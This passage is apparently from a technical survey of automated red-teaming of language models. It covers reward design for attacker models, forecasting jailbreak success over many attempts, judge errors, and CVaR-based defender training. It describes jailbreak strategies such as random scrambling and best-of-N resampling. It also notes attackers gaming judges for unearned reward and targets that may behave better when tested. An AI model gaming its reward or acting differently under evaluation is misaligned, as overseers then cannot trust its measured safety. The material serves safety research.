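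*Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) describes another approach, in which the attacker is trained to write each prompt with a probability proportional to its expected harm. This limits how much it can favour the worst prompts. If 1,000 prompts each had an expected harm of 0.1 and one had an expected harm of 1, the attacker would write the worst prompt only about 1% of the time. The approach is sensible for collecting many kinds of failure but poor for concentrating on the most serious ones.

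In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming* (2024), Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI had a language model write thousands of different goals and gave the attacker one at a time. The attacker was trained to maximize its average reward over goals it couldn't choose, which in principle stopped it from spending all its effort on the easiest. It made a series of attempts at each goal. The researchers multiplied its reward for success by scores for how close the attempt was to an example of the goal, how much its style differed from earlier attempts and how short it was. They tested the method on GPT-4 Turbo.

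| Attacker | Success rate | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting, without training | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| With a novelty bonus | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| With goals, one attempt at a time | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| With goals, several attempts | 0.86 | 0.15 |

Multi-step training thus lowered the success rate by ten points but made the attacks much more varied. However, the success rates in the table come from a general moderation classifier. Judged by the specific criterion for each goal, the multi-step attacker succeeded only 3% of the time and the single-step attacker 15%. The reward for success was half the moderation score and half the goal-specific score, so an attacker could earn half of it with attacks unrelated to its goal, and often did. In a second task, where the goal-specific score was the only measure of success, the multi-step attacker succeeded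 42% of the time, and its attacks were nearly as diverse as those of an untrained attacker.

Measures of variety can also mislead. Beutel and colleagues needed the score for brevity partly because an attacker can look more original by adding arbitrary text. Yun and colleagues found that prompts could differ widely by the standard text measure even when nearly all of them concerned the same kind of harm, so they also compared harm categories.

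Their own solution was to periodically train the target to refuse the prompts found so far, then restart the attacker from scratch. The old prompts no longer earned a reward, so the attacker had to find different ones. After five rounds, they compared this method with the ordinary GFlowNet attacker. About 31% of the new method's prompts worked on a target trained to refuse the GFlowNet's prompts, but only 0.07% of the GFlowNet's prompts worked on a target trained to refuse the new method's. The extra training added about 6% to the time.

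This is strong evidence that the method finds failures that attacks on a fixed target miss. It is less useful for estimating how bad those failures are on average, because each round attacks a different model. A prompt from the fifth round may well work on the original target too, but a developer would have to test that separately.

### When harms are added up

For multi-turn conversations, the designer has to decide how to combine the harm scores from each turn. If the attacker's reward is their sum, 30 replies with a harm of 0.1 give a reward of 3, while one reply with a harm of 1 among 29 harmless ones gives a reward of 1. Summing over a batch of separate prompts has the same effect. A sum also favours long conversations, so an attacker could get a higher reward by prolonging a mildly bad exchange than by provoking a serious failure.

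Bullwinkel and colleagues avoid most of this by treating each turn as a separate training example with its own reward. They end the conversation when a reply scores above 0.9. With summed rewards, that rule would favor replies that stay below the threshold, since five replies at 0.85 would total 4.25, while an immediate 0.95 would end the conversation with a total of 0.95. However, when turns are scored separately, an opening message that only prepares for a later success gets no credit from the target's reply. A second judge partly makes up for this by scoring how well the attacker's messages build on each other.

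Adding scores also assumes that they measure severity. In Yun and colleagues' system, a score is the classifier's estimated probability that a reply is toxic. If the classifier is well calibrated, ten replies that each score 0.1 will include one toxic reply on average, but the total does not measure how serious that reply would be.

GRPO also changes the balance between harms. It takes each attack's reward, subtracts the average for a group of attacks on the same request, and divides by the group's standard deviation. A request whose replies score between 0 and 0.1 can therefore influence the attacker as much as one whose replies score between 0 and 1. This scaling removes much of the difference in severity between requests, even when the judge grades severity.

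With success-or-failure rewards, each successful attack on a request gets a weight of $\sqrt{(1-s)/s}$, where $s$ is the fraction of attacks on that request that succeed. A lone success among 16 attacks gets 3.9, while each of 15 successes among 16 gets 0.26. For large groups, and ignoring the drift penalty, the attacker in effect maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{s}$ over requests instead of the average of $s$. This encourages progress on requests where the attacker nearly always fails. In Tava's original runs, lone successes supplied between 45% and 66% of the positive training signal over the first three updates, and less than 8% over the last three.

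### When the judge is wrong

The derivation of $q^*$ holds for any score, including a mistaken one. Suppose the one harmful prompt in 1,000 from the earlier table is actually harmless, but the judge always wrongly scores the reply as harmful. In an ordinary test, that mistake would add 0.001 to the average, but an attacker trained with $\beta=0.1$ would send that prompt 96% of the time.

Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026) studied such mistakes at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*. They were training an attacker to get past guardrails, the filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. In one task, the attacker had to hide a particular piece of personal data from a detector. It could easily cheat by leaving the data out, because the detector would then correctly find nothing. Their system withholds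 the reward if the data is missing, but this isn't trivial to check because a genuine attack may disguise the data. An older language-model check wrongly found the data in 13.5% of the prompts that lacked it. The best newer check did so in 2.5%.

In other tasks, a language model, Opus 4.8, judged whether the reply had broken a chosen policy. The researchers picked out 274 supposed successes where the judge's explanation suggested that it had flagged some other kind of bad behaviour. One researcher reviewed all 274 by hand and found that none had achieved the chosen goal. An attacker can therefore earn a reward without causing the chosen failure, but the review doesn't show how common this error is because the researchers selected suspicious cases.

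Replacing the judge isn't straightforward. Jev, a specialised model, correctly rejected 223 of the 274 false successes. But across a larger set of recorded conversations, it also rejected about a third of the successes that Opus had accepted, some of which were presumably real. Another model, trained on Opus's verdicts, agreed with Opus 92% of the time, but that doesn't show it would avoid Opus's mistakes. Liu, Kemik and colleagues didn't test whether a different judge would change what the attacker learns. They also note that a judge's error doesn't prove that the attacker has learned to exploit it.

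Developers often add simple rules to close the loopholes they notice. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave the attacker no credit for a prompt if formatting such as numbered lists suggested that the prompt itself answered the harmful request. They also set the target's reward to zero when it answered an English request largely in another script, which might otherwise have let the target evade the judge. They used different judges for training and final evaluation, which reduces the risk that the reported success rate merely reflects the training judge's quirks. Tava used the same classifier for both, without a human check, so the classifier's biases may account for some of the shift towards hypothetical framings.

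Harms that the judge misses are harder to discover than false alarms. People can spot false alarms by reading the attacker's most successful transcripts, but missed harms don't appear there, and training makes the prompts that caused them less common. Perez and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold at which the judge calls a reply harmful, which would catch more of these harms. But training would then also reward the attacker for the additional false alarms.

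## Counting success within many attempts

An attacker trained on average harm is rewarded for succeeding more often, but a person who wants a chatbot's help with a crime needs only one usable answer. *Red-TTT* (2026), which describes a method for jailbreaking (getting past a model's safety training), is based on this difference. An attack succeeds if any attempt does, so raising the average reward may not find the rare prompt that works.

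In practice, testers look for the worst answer in a fixed number of attempts. With a binary judge, all that matters is whether any attempt succeeded. Write $s_{ij}=1$ if the judge counts attempt $j$ at request $i$ as a success, and $s_{ij}=0$ otherwise. For $m$ harmful requests, the attack success rate at $N$ is

$$\mathrm{ASR@}N=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{j\le N}s_{ij}\Big]$$

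ASR@1 is the ordinary success rate for single attempts. ASR@N is the share of requests on which at least one of $N$ attempts succeeds, so it can't fall as $N$ grows. Measuring ASR@1000 directly on 159 requests takes 159,000 attacks, and the tester has to repeat the measurement for every new attacker or target.

### From 100 attempts to 1,000

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes SABER, a method for forecasting ASR@N from far fewer than $N$ attempts. SABER starts from each request's probability $\theta$ of succeeding on a single attempt. If attempts are independent, the probability that all $N$ fail is $(1-\theta)^N$, which shrinks exponentially as $N$ grows.

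A request is unbroken if every attempt so far has failed. The share of unbroken requests shrinks more slowly when requests vary in difficulty, because the easy ones soon succeed and the hard ones remain. If every request has a 50% chance of success per attempt, only 0.1% will be unbroken after ten attempts. If the chances are instead spread evenly between 0% and 100%, ASR@1 is still 50%, but 9% of requests will be unbroken after ten attempts.

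Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in jailbreaking data for Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini models. For each of 159 requests, the probability that every attempt failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts, but the average of this probability across requests followed a power law. They proved that, under mild conditions, a power law with exponent $a$ appears only if the density of requests near $\theta=0$ is proportional to $\theta^{a-1}$. The requests that almost never succeed therefore determine the shape of the average curve at large $N$.

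SABER assumes that $\theta$ follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with density proportional to $\theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1}$. The share of unbroken requests after $N$ attempts is the average of $(1-\theta)^N$ over this distribution:

$$1-\mathrm{ASR@}N=\frac{B(a,\,b+N)}{B(a,\,b)}=\frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(b+N)}{\Gamma(a+b+N)}\approx\frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)}\,N^{-a}$$

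Here $B(a,b)$ is the constant that makes the density integrate to 1, and $\Gamma$ extends the factorial to non-integers. Multiplying the density by $(1-\theta)^N$ only raises the power of $(1-\theta)$ from $b-1$ to $b+N-1$, so the average is a ratio of two such constants. The last step holds because $\Gamma(b+N)/\Gamma(a+b+N)$ is approximately $N^{-a}$ for large $N$.

A small $a$ means that many requests have a chance close to zero, so extra attempts bring slow progress. (Feng and colleagues reverse this relationship in one passage, but their formulas agree with it.) To forecast, they divide the formula for $N$ attempts by the same formula for a smaller number $n$ that they have actually tried. The awkward constant cancels:

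$$\mathrm{ASR@}N\approx 1-(1-\mathrm{ASR@}n)\Big(\frac{n}{N}\Big)^{a}$$

Suppose an attack succeeds on 30% of requests within 100 attempts, and $a=0.4$. Making ten times as many attempts multiplies the share of unbroken requests by $0.1^{0.4}$, or about 0.40, which reduces it from 70% to 28%. The forecast for ASR@1000 is therefore about 72%. The forecast for 10,000 attempts is 89%, and reaching 95% would take about 73,000 attempts.

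Feng and colleagues tested the method with three attackers, two targets and two judges on 159 requests from HarmBench. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted ASR@1000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. The baseline assumes that each request's observed success rate is its true one, so it treats a request with no successes in 100 attempts as unbreakable and a request with even one success as almost certain to be broken again within 1,000. It therefore predicts that ASR@1000 will be about the same as ASR@100, which in the example above would mean forecasting 30% instead of 72%.

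That baseline is easy to beat, since its error is roughly the amount by which success rates rose between 100 and 1,000 attempts. Still, an error of 1.66 points is small enough to be useful. It grew only to 2.1 points when the researchers fitted the model to 80 requests, and to 2.9 with 40. They also ran the calculation backwards to predict how many attempts an attack needs for a 95% success rate. In one case they predicted 466 attempts and the true number was 484. In another they predicted 382 and the true number was 320.

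Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, had already fitted a Beta distribution to counts of successes in jailbreaking, mathematics and programming. Their forecasts were much better than those from the usual method, which fits a straight line to the early results on logarithmic axes and sometimes predicted success rates above 100%. The points used to fit the line aren't independent, because they all come from the same attempts, and the power law may not hold yet when $N$ is small. Feng and colleagues' forecasts were also better than a straight line's, but they didn't compare their method with this earlier one.

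Any forecast of this kind depends on requests that have not yet succeeded. The Beta distribution gives every request a chance of success above zero, so the model predicts that every attack will eventually succeed on every request. If 10% of requests were unbreakable, the real curve would level off at 90%, and 100 attempts per request might not reveal this. Feng and colleagues checked their forecasts only up to 1,000 attempts, and they warn that the fitted numbers could change with a different set of requests.

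The power law can also fail in the other direction. Schaeffer and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B had no group of highly resistant requests, and the share of requests still unbroken fell faster than any power law. The approach also assumes that attempts are independent and have the same chance of success. Kazdan and colleagues exclude attackers that adapt their prompts to earlier replies, and many of the strongest attackers do this.

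### Why the stronger attack depends on the number of attempts

Suppose one attack always works on 40% of requests and never works on the rest. Its success rate is 40% no matter how many attempts are made. A second attack has a 10% chance of working on each attempt, whatever the request. Its success rate is 10% after one attempt, roughly matches the first attack's after five, and reaches 79% after 15.

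Feng and colleagues observed a reversal like this on GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. One attack, ADV-LLM, uses a trained model to write text that it adds to the request. The other scrambles or re-capitalises letters at random. ADV-LLM had the higher ASR@1, but random scrambling had overtaken it by 15 attempts. By 1,000 attempts, scrambling had succeeded on 93% of requests and ADV-LLM on 75%.

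*Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025) reports another reversal. Its attacker chooses among ten styles, such as slang or role play, according to how the target has responded. On its first attempt against GPT-4o, it succeeded 29.8% of the time, compared with 48.2% for a rival attack called Atoxia. Within ten attempts, it succeeded on 93.3% of requests and Atoxia on 82.4%. These figures are less solid because Atoxia's results come from an earlier paper and any answer without a standard refusal phrase counted as a success. An evasive answer could therefore count as a success, and ten attempts give more chances for this to happen.

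A developer who ranks attacks by ASR@1 could therefore discard the one most useful to a persistent user. Ranking models by ASR@1 has the same problem, since a model that refuses nearly every request on the first attempt may have a small chance of complying with many of them or only a few.

### Rewarding the best of k tries

Instead of measuring the best of several tries after training, a designer can train the attacker to maximise it. This objective is called max@k:

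$$J_k=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{i\le k}h_i\Big]$$

where $h_1,\dots,h_k$ are the harm scores of the $k$ tries. With $k=1$ it is expected harm, and as $k$ grows it approaches the worst output that the attacker can produce. With a binary judge and independent tries, it is ASR@k.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) scores each session by the attacker's best attempt. The attacker sends a prompt, sees the reply and its score, and writes a new prompt, for a total of five rounds. Four useless attempts followed by a very harmful one therefore score higher than five mildly harmful ones. The researchers ran several sessions for each attack and trained the attacker across them with GRPO, which compares attempts within a group.

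Most work on max@k concerns mathematics and programming, where a model may submit several answers and only one has to be right. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) derives the training rule for graded scores. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, explain the rule through expected improvement. Each attempt is credited with the amount by which its score exceeds the best of the other $k-1$ attempts, or zero if it doesn't.

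With a binary judge, a success counts only if the other $k-1$ tries all fail. If $s$ is the attacker's success rate on a request, the probability of this is $(1-s)^{k-1}$. For $k=10$, a success earns on average 0.2% of the full reward on a request where half of all attacks work, and 91% on a request where 1% work. The reward therefore gives the attacker almost no incentive to improve on requests it already breaks often.

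This rule makes training noisy because every try gets a reward of zero or more, even one the attacker should make less often. Takashiro and colleagues reduce the noise by subtracting from each try's reward the average improvement among the other tries, calculated as if that try had never happened. When they trained a small Llama model on mathematics, this cut the variance of the training signal by 77% compared with a method without the subtraction.

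*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that training with $k$ above 1 kept a model's answers more varied and led it to solve more problems. Training with the same $k$ as the final test usually gave the best result. Using a $k$ above 1 could also help train attackers that settle on one kind of prompt, as Tava's did. But the models in the paper were solving problems, not attacking another model, so the benefit may not carry over.

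The objective also changes how an attacker should use its tries. *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli, 2026) gives an example with a safe option and a risky one. Suppose an attacker has two tries, and that the safe prompt produces a harm of 0.5 with probability 0.9, while the risky prompt produces a harm of 1 with probability 0.25. Otherwise, each produces no harm.

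| Plan | Expected best of two |
|---|---|
| Risky prompt twice | 0.44 |
| Safe prompt twice | 0.50 |
| One of each | 0.59 |
| Safe first, then risky only if the safe prompt worked | 0.61 |

An attacker that maximises average harm uses the safe prompt both times, since it averages 0.45 against 0.25 for the risky one. Under max@k, a second harm of 0.5 adds nothing to the first, so an attacker that has already scored 0.5 can try the risky prompt without lowering its score. If the safe prompt fails, trying it again is the better choice.

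Poiani and colleagues prove that an attacker can play optimally by tracking only the best result so far, along with its own position and score in the current attempt. For large $k$, adapting to the best result so far raises the expected best result on some problems by about 24% over any plan that ignores earlier results. A forecast such as SABER's, which treats attempts as independent, may therefore understate what an adaptive attacker could achieve with the same budget.

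They also show that learning to maximise the best of $k$ tries has the disadvantage of needing about $k$ times as many samples as learning to maximise the average. A prompt with a one in 1,000 chance of causing great harm barely affects the average, but it matters a lot to someone with 1,000 tries, so the attacker has to estimate such small chances accurately.

### The expected maximum as a risk measure

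Now suppose that the attacker has stopped learning and draws its prompts from a fixed distribution. The expected maximum of $k$ independent draws is then a risk measure in its own right. It is a weighted average of quantiles:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{i\le k}h_i\Big]=\int_0^1 Q_u\;k(1-u)^{k-1}\,du$$

The weight on quantile $Q_u$ is $k$ at the worst outcome and falls smoothly towards zero for milder ones. With $k=100$, the worst 1% of outcomes get 63% of the weight, the next 4% get 36%, and the remaining 95% together get less than 1%. CVaR at α = 1% instead weights the worst 1% of outcomes equally and gives the rest no weight.

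Sun and Yao (2017), in *On coherency and other properties of MAXVAR*, prove that this measure, which they call MAXVAR, is also a weighted average of CVaRs. For $k \ge 2$, the CVaR with tail fraction $\alpha$ has weight $k(k-1)\,\alpha(1-\alpha)^{k-2}$. The weight is largest at $\alpha=1/(k-1)$, so the best of 100 draws mostly reflects CVaRs with tail fractions around 1%.

They also prove that the measure is coherent. It is subadditive for the same reason as the worst case, because the maximum is subadditive in every set of $k$ draws and averaging preserves the inequality. The other axioms follow from the definition, since adding a constant to every harm or doubling every harm does the same to the maximum.

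The rude model A and the dangerous model B from the earlier comparison have the same mean harm, 0.01. The expected worst harm in 1,000 conversations is 1.0 for A and 9.95 for B, very close to their CVaRs at α = 0.1%. The expected worst harm in $k$ conversations is higher for B at any $k$ above 1, whereas CVaR at α = 1% is the same for both models. The number of attempts $k$ is also easier to interpret than the tail fraction α, because a developer can ask how many times a user might plausibly try but has no similar guide to choosing α.

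These results require the draws to come from one fixed distribution, so they don't apply to an attacker that rewrites its prompt after each reply or is still being trained.

### Searching for the judge's mistakes

The more answers a judge scores, the more chances it has to make a mistake. Suppose it wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, and the target never gives a harmful one. ASR@1 will be a negligible 0.1%, but ASR@1000 will be 63% and ASR@10,000 will be nearly 100%.

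Graded scores have the same problem. Suppose every answer deserves a 2 on a scale from 1 to 10, and the judge's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of 100 scores will be about 4.5 on average, and the highest of 1,000 about 5.2. The average score would stay near 2 because errors in both directions cancel out, but the highest score goes to an answer that the judge's error made look worse than it is.

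Forecasting doesn't remove the judge's errors. SABER defines an attempt to include the attacker, the target and the judge, so a false alarm from the judge counts as a success. For random-scrambling attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, ASR@1000 was 98% according to one judge and 88% according to another. If the judge had a constant false-alarm rate, every request would have at least a small chance of apparent success on each attempt. The share of unbroken requests would then eventually fall exponentially as attempts increased, and the target would seem to have no resistant requests.

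*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides evidence that such errors distort real results. People labelled 6,642 answers that an automated judge had flagged as harmful, taken from four models under five kinds of attack. One attack, best-of-N sampling, tried up to 10,000 altered versions of each request. In a test on a small Gemma model, it had the highest success rate of the attacks compared, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged answers that people agreed were harmful.

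The researchers also ran four other judges on a balanced sample of the labelled answers and found them little better than chance. That accuracy applies only to this sample, which left out the obvious refusals that make up most of what a judge sees and kept only answers that one judge had already counted as successes, rightly or wrongly. But ASR@N depends on these answers, so the result casts doubt on any ASR@N reported without a human check.

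The simplest remedy is to retest each apparent success. If the judge's mistakes are random and occur once in 1,000 answers, ten fresh answers to a harmless prompt have only a 1% chance of producing another false alarm. Fresh answers don't help if the judge always misgrades a certain style of reply. Adding judges may not help either, because in this study they were sometimes almost unanimous and still wrong. A person has to read the answers behind any serious finding.

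The researchers recommend collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first. If only 20% of flagged answers are really harmful, one flagged answer gives a 20% chance that the attack has worked. With ten, the chance that at least one is really harmful rises to 89%, if the judge's errors are independent. Multiplying a success rate by 20% would therefore understate the success of an attack that had produced ten flagged answers per request. A tester could learn more by reading the flagged answers.

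### Failures that few people would ever see

A real failure can still be too rare to matter. If a prompt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of drawing a harmful answer, a tester who sends it 10,000 times has a 63% chance of seeing at least one, but a user who sends it once almost certainly won't see any. Resampling helps here too, because fresh answers give a fair estimate of how often the prompt works. Results from the original search tend to overstate that rate because the search stopped when it got a harmful answer.

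The usual reply is that determined users retry. Feng and colleagues argue that attackers can automate thousands of parallel attempts, so tests that allow few attempts understate the risk. ASR@N is the more relevant measure when the attacker wants instructions for a crime and can recognise a good answer.

The right $N$ depends on what the service allows. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out commercial models partly because harmful queries often led to account suspensions. An attacker might face the same obstacle, although one with many accounts could spread the attempts among them. If anyone can download a model's weights, only computing power limits the number of attempts. The same ASR@10,000 could therefore be realistic for an open model and far too pessimistic for a closely monitored one.

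Persistence also matters less for accidents. A user who wants correct medical advice won't keep asking until the chatbot says something dangerous. The attempts come from many users, most of whom ask once. The number of accidents depends on the failure rate per answer and on how many users send such prompts, and ASR@N for one persistent attacker doesn't measure either.

### When two success rates are comparable

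Chouldechova and colleagues object to comparing rates that count success in different ways. Their main example is a comparison between one attack that succeeded on 89% of requests and another, called GCG, that succeeded on 31%. The first attack sampled 392 answers to each request and kept the one that a scoring model rated highest, while GCG had one answer per request. If a request has just a 1% chance of success per answer, 392 answers will include at least one success 98% of the time. The gap therefore doesn't show that the first attack has any advantage beyond making more attempts.

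The winning method's claimed advantage came from varying the sampling settings, such as temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment with 49 samples at each setting. The success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the rate for the best of 49 rose with temperature. Some requests that had almost never worked now worked occasionally, while others worked less often, so the average barely changed but many more requests had a chance of working at least once in 49 attempts.

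They also looked at a study of 17 jailbreaks that allowed each about 50 attempts but gave the unaltered requests only one. On Llama 2 7B, the best jailbreak had a success rate of 88%, and most of the others scored below 60%. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the unaltered requests 50 times each at a high temperature, 83% succeeded. The comparison is approximate because the judges weren't identical, but it suggests that much of these jailbreaks' apparent effectiveness came from repetition. A new attack should have to beat resampling the unaltered requests with the same number of attempts.

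Giving two models the same number of attempts doesn't make their success rates comparable if the judge makes different mistakes on each. Suppose both models give harmful answers to half of the requests, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each model. On the first model, it catches 76% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of harmless ones, so the measured success rate is 46%. On the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. The second model looks less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes on it. Researchers who report only the judge's overall accuracy would miss this.

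If the requests are poorly chosen, a high success rate may mean only that the model is answering reasonable questions. Some "harmful" requests in the study of 17 jailbreaks asked for tips on using adult dating apps or asked how the subscription model of adult websites works. Chouldechova and colleagues found that only one of ten requests about political activities clearly broke OpenAI's policy.

### What a success or failure proves

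Even a well-measured success rate may be weak evidence of whether a model is safe. Kaur asks how much an attack's result should change a developer's mind. Let $q_1$ be the chance that a whole attack campaign succeeds if the model is unsafe, and $q_0$ the chance that it succeeds if the model's risk is acceptable. A failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by $(1-q_1)/(1-q_0)$, and a successful one multiplies them by $q_1/q_0$.

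| $q_1$ | $q_0$ | Odds multiplied by, after a failure | Odds multiplied by, after a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 1.06 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

All three campaigns break an unsafe model 90% of the time. Suppose a developer starts with a 50% probability that the model is unsafe. One failure of the 0.9/0.1 campaign lowers that probability to 10%, while one failure of the 0.9/0.85 campaign lowers it only to 40%. The 0.9/0.9 campaign breaks safe and unsafe models equally often, so neither a success nor a failure should change the developer's estimate.

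Kaur measures this evidence in bits, where one bit halves or doubles the odds. A single failure of the 0.9/0.1 campaign provides 3.17 bits, while five independent failures of the 0.9/0.85 campaign provide 2.92 bits in total. A fixed benchmark used to distinguish a harm rate of one in 1,000 from one in 2,000 would need about 4,400 clean answers to provide as much evidence as the single failure.

Kaur works in the research laboratory of APIsec, a security company that stands to benefit from the argument that skilled attacks can be worth more than large benchmarks. Anyone can check the arithmetic, but the inputs are weak because the values of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.1 are illustrations and don't describe any real attack. To estimate $q_1$, a laboratory would have to run its attack on a model known to be unsafe, and Kaur says that almost none report doing so. Estimating $q_0$ is harder because it requires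 a model that everyone accepts as safe enough. If the target behaves better when it detects a test, even a careful estimate of $q_1$ will be too high, and a failed attack will look more reassuring than it should.

This puts a limit on how large $N$ should be. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success against an unsafe model and a 0.01% chance against a safe one. With 300 attempts, an attack breaks the unsafe model 95% of the time and the safe one 3% of the time, which separates them well. With 100,000 attempts, it breaks both almost every time. The models would still differ in the average number of attempts before the first success, about 100 for the unsafe model and 10,000 for the safe one, but a report that gives only ASR@100,000 omits this difference.

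## Training on the worst few percent: CVaR in reinforcement learning

A designer who cares most about the worst 1% of outcomes can train on CVaR directly. The learner can be a defender, a model trained to give safer answers, which tries to reduce the harm in its own worst 1%, or an attacker, which tries to increase that harm. The two objectives differ only by a sign, but researchers developed the mathematics for cautious learners, like the defender, in fields such as finance.

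### From the worst samples to a training step

Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, worked out how a learner can improve its CVaR by trial and error. They write in terms of rewards. In terms of harm, each training step goes as follows:

1. Sample a batch of $N$ answers and sort them by harm score.
2. Take the score in position $\alpha N$ from the top as the estimate of the quantile.
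3. Discard every answer that scores below it.
4. Weight each remaining answer by how far its score exceeds the quantile.
5. Make those answers less likely, in proportion to their weights. An attacker makes its highest-scoring attempts more likely instead.

Suppose α is 1% and the ten highest scores in a batch of 1,000 run from 0.9 down to 0.4. The estimated quantile is 0.4, so the worst answer gets a weight of 0.5, one that scores 0.6 gets 0.2, and the tenth gets 0. The other 990 answers have no effect.

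The rule follows from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, in which CVaR is the minimum over $t$ of $t+\mathbb{E}[\max(h-t,0)]/\alpha$. At the minimum, a tiny change in $t$ makes no difference, so $t$ can stay fixed at the quantile $Q_\alpha$ while the learner's parameters $\theta$ change. Only the expectation then needs differentiating:

$$\nabla_\theta M_\alpha=\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(h-Q_\alpha,\,0)\;\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta\big]$$

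Here $p_\theta$ is the probability that the learner gives to the sampled answer. In ordinary reinforcement learning, subtracting any constant from the scores leaves the expected gradient unchanged, but for CVaR the constant has to be the quantile. An answer exactly at the quantile should have no weight, because if it dropped out of the tail, another with the same score would replace it and CVaR would stay the same. Tamar and colleagues show that using only the worst answers without subtracting the quantile can make the error in the gradient arbitrarily large.

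This method has trouble with a binary judge, which scores each answer 0 or 1. If the model fails less often than α, the quantile is 0 and every failure gets a weight of 1, so training follows the ordinary gradient for average harm, multiplied by $1/\alpha$. If the model fails more often than α, the quantile is 1 and no answer exceeds it, so the gradient is zero. At α = 1%, a model that fails 2% of the time would learn nothing. Tamar and colleagues assume continuous scores and suggest adding a little noise to discrete ones, but with a binary judge that would only rank the failures at random.

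### Ten useful answers in a thousand

The main drawback of CVaR training is that it wastes samples. At α = 1%, a batch of 1,000 answers has ten in the tail, and one of those only sets the threshold. Getting 1,000 answers into the tail would take a batch of 100,000. The estimate is also slightly biased, because the quantile comes from the same batch. The bias shrinks as the batch grows, and the proof that training converges requires batches that keep growing, though very slowly.

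Tamar and colleagues tested the method on a version of the video game Tetris in which clearing four lines at once earned 16 points and clearing them one at a time earned four. One player trained to maximize its average score and another to maximize its average score in its worst 5% of games, with 1,000 games per update. The second player's worst games improved, but its average score fell. The two players differed most in how they treated deep gaps in the stack of blocks, which the second player avoided creating. Filling such a gap can clear several lines at once, but waiting for the right block lets the stack grow dangerously high.

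Another test used an α of 1% and only 200 games per update, which left two games in the tail. Drawing bad games more often through importance sampling made training more than twice as fast.

### When harm builds up over many turns

Harm can accumulate over a conversation, so the tail might consist of whole conversations. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, extended the adversary interpretation of CVaR to such cases. Their adversary can change the probabilities at every step, but the factors by which it multiplies them must have a product of at most $1/\alpha$ along any path, so it can't make the worst happen at every turn. At α = 1%, it could make one unlucky turn 100 times as likely, or two unlucky turns each ten times as likely.

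Their algorithm finds the best cautious policy by tracking the remaining tail fraction. If the adversary makes a turn ten times as likely, the algorithm evaluates the rest of the conversation at α = 10% instead of 1%. Once the fraction reaches 100%, only the average harm of the remaining turns matters. The best reply can therefore differ between two conversations that have reached the same point, depending on how they got there.

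This algorithm needs a list of all possible states and the probabilities of moving between them. Chow and colleagues used it to plan routes across a grid with thousands of states. The number of possible conversations is far larger, so language-model training has to rely on sampling instead. The Tetris player chose moves without using its score so far, so its training may have missed the best policy.

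A designer could instead take the tail over single turns. In *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) do much the same for the costs of running machines. They note that this measure can't distinguish isolated bad periods from clusters of them. For a chatbot, ten harmful replies to one vulnerable person would count the same as one harmful reply to each of ten people.

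### Training a second model to find bad answers

Ordinary reinforcement learning directly reduces the probability of a bad answer only when the model gives that answer during training. As training succeeds, bad answers become rarer, and so do the corrections. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) presents RePULSe, a method that tries to solve this problem by training a second model to find bad answers.

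This second model, the sampler, sees the same prompts as the defender and learns to write answers that a reward model scores poorly. If harm $h$ is the negative of the reward, the sampler aims for the distribution

$$\sigma(y\mid x)\;\propto\; p_\theta(y\mid x)\,e^{\kappa h(x,y)}$$

where $\kappa$ sets how strongly it favours harm. The best attacker under a drift penalty has the same exponential form, but this version applies it to answers instead of prompts. It favours answers that are both harmful and fairly likely, so the sampler doesn't waste effort on things the defender would never write. The distribution moves as the defender improves, and the sampler keeps following it.

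The researchers wanted the sampler to find many kinds of bad answer, so they trained it with a form of KL divergence that heavily penalises missing any of them. They also reweighted its answers to correct for the remaining differences from $\sigma$. The defender then minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}[r(x,y)]\;+\;c\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\sigma}[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)]$$

with $\sigma$ held fixed during each update. The first term rewards good answers $r$ in the usual way, and the second lowers the probability of the bad answers that the sampler finds. A weight $c$ between 0.1 and 0.2 usually worked best. Larger values hurt average performance too much, and smaller ones did little about bad answers.

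An earlier version of the second term compared each bad answer with the average of the bad answers, so it raised the probability of those that were better than that average. The defender soon learned to give bad answers that weren't quite the worst. The CVaR gradient avoids this problem by comparing each answer in the tail with the mildest one there, so it doesn't raise the probability of any of them.

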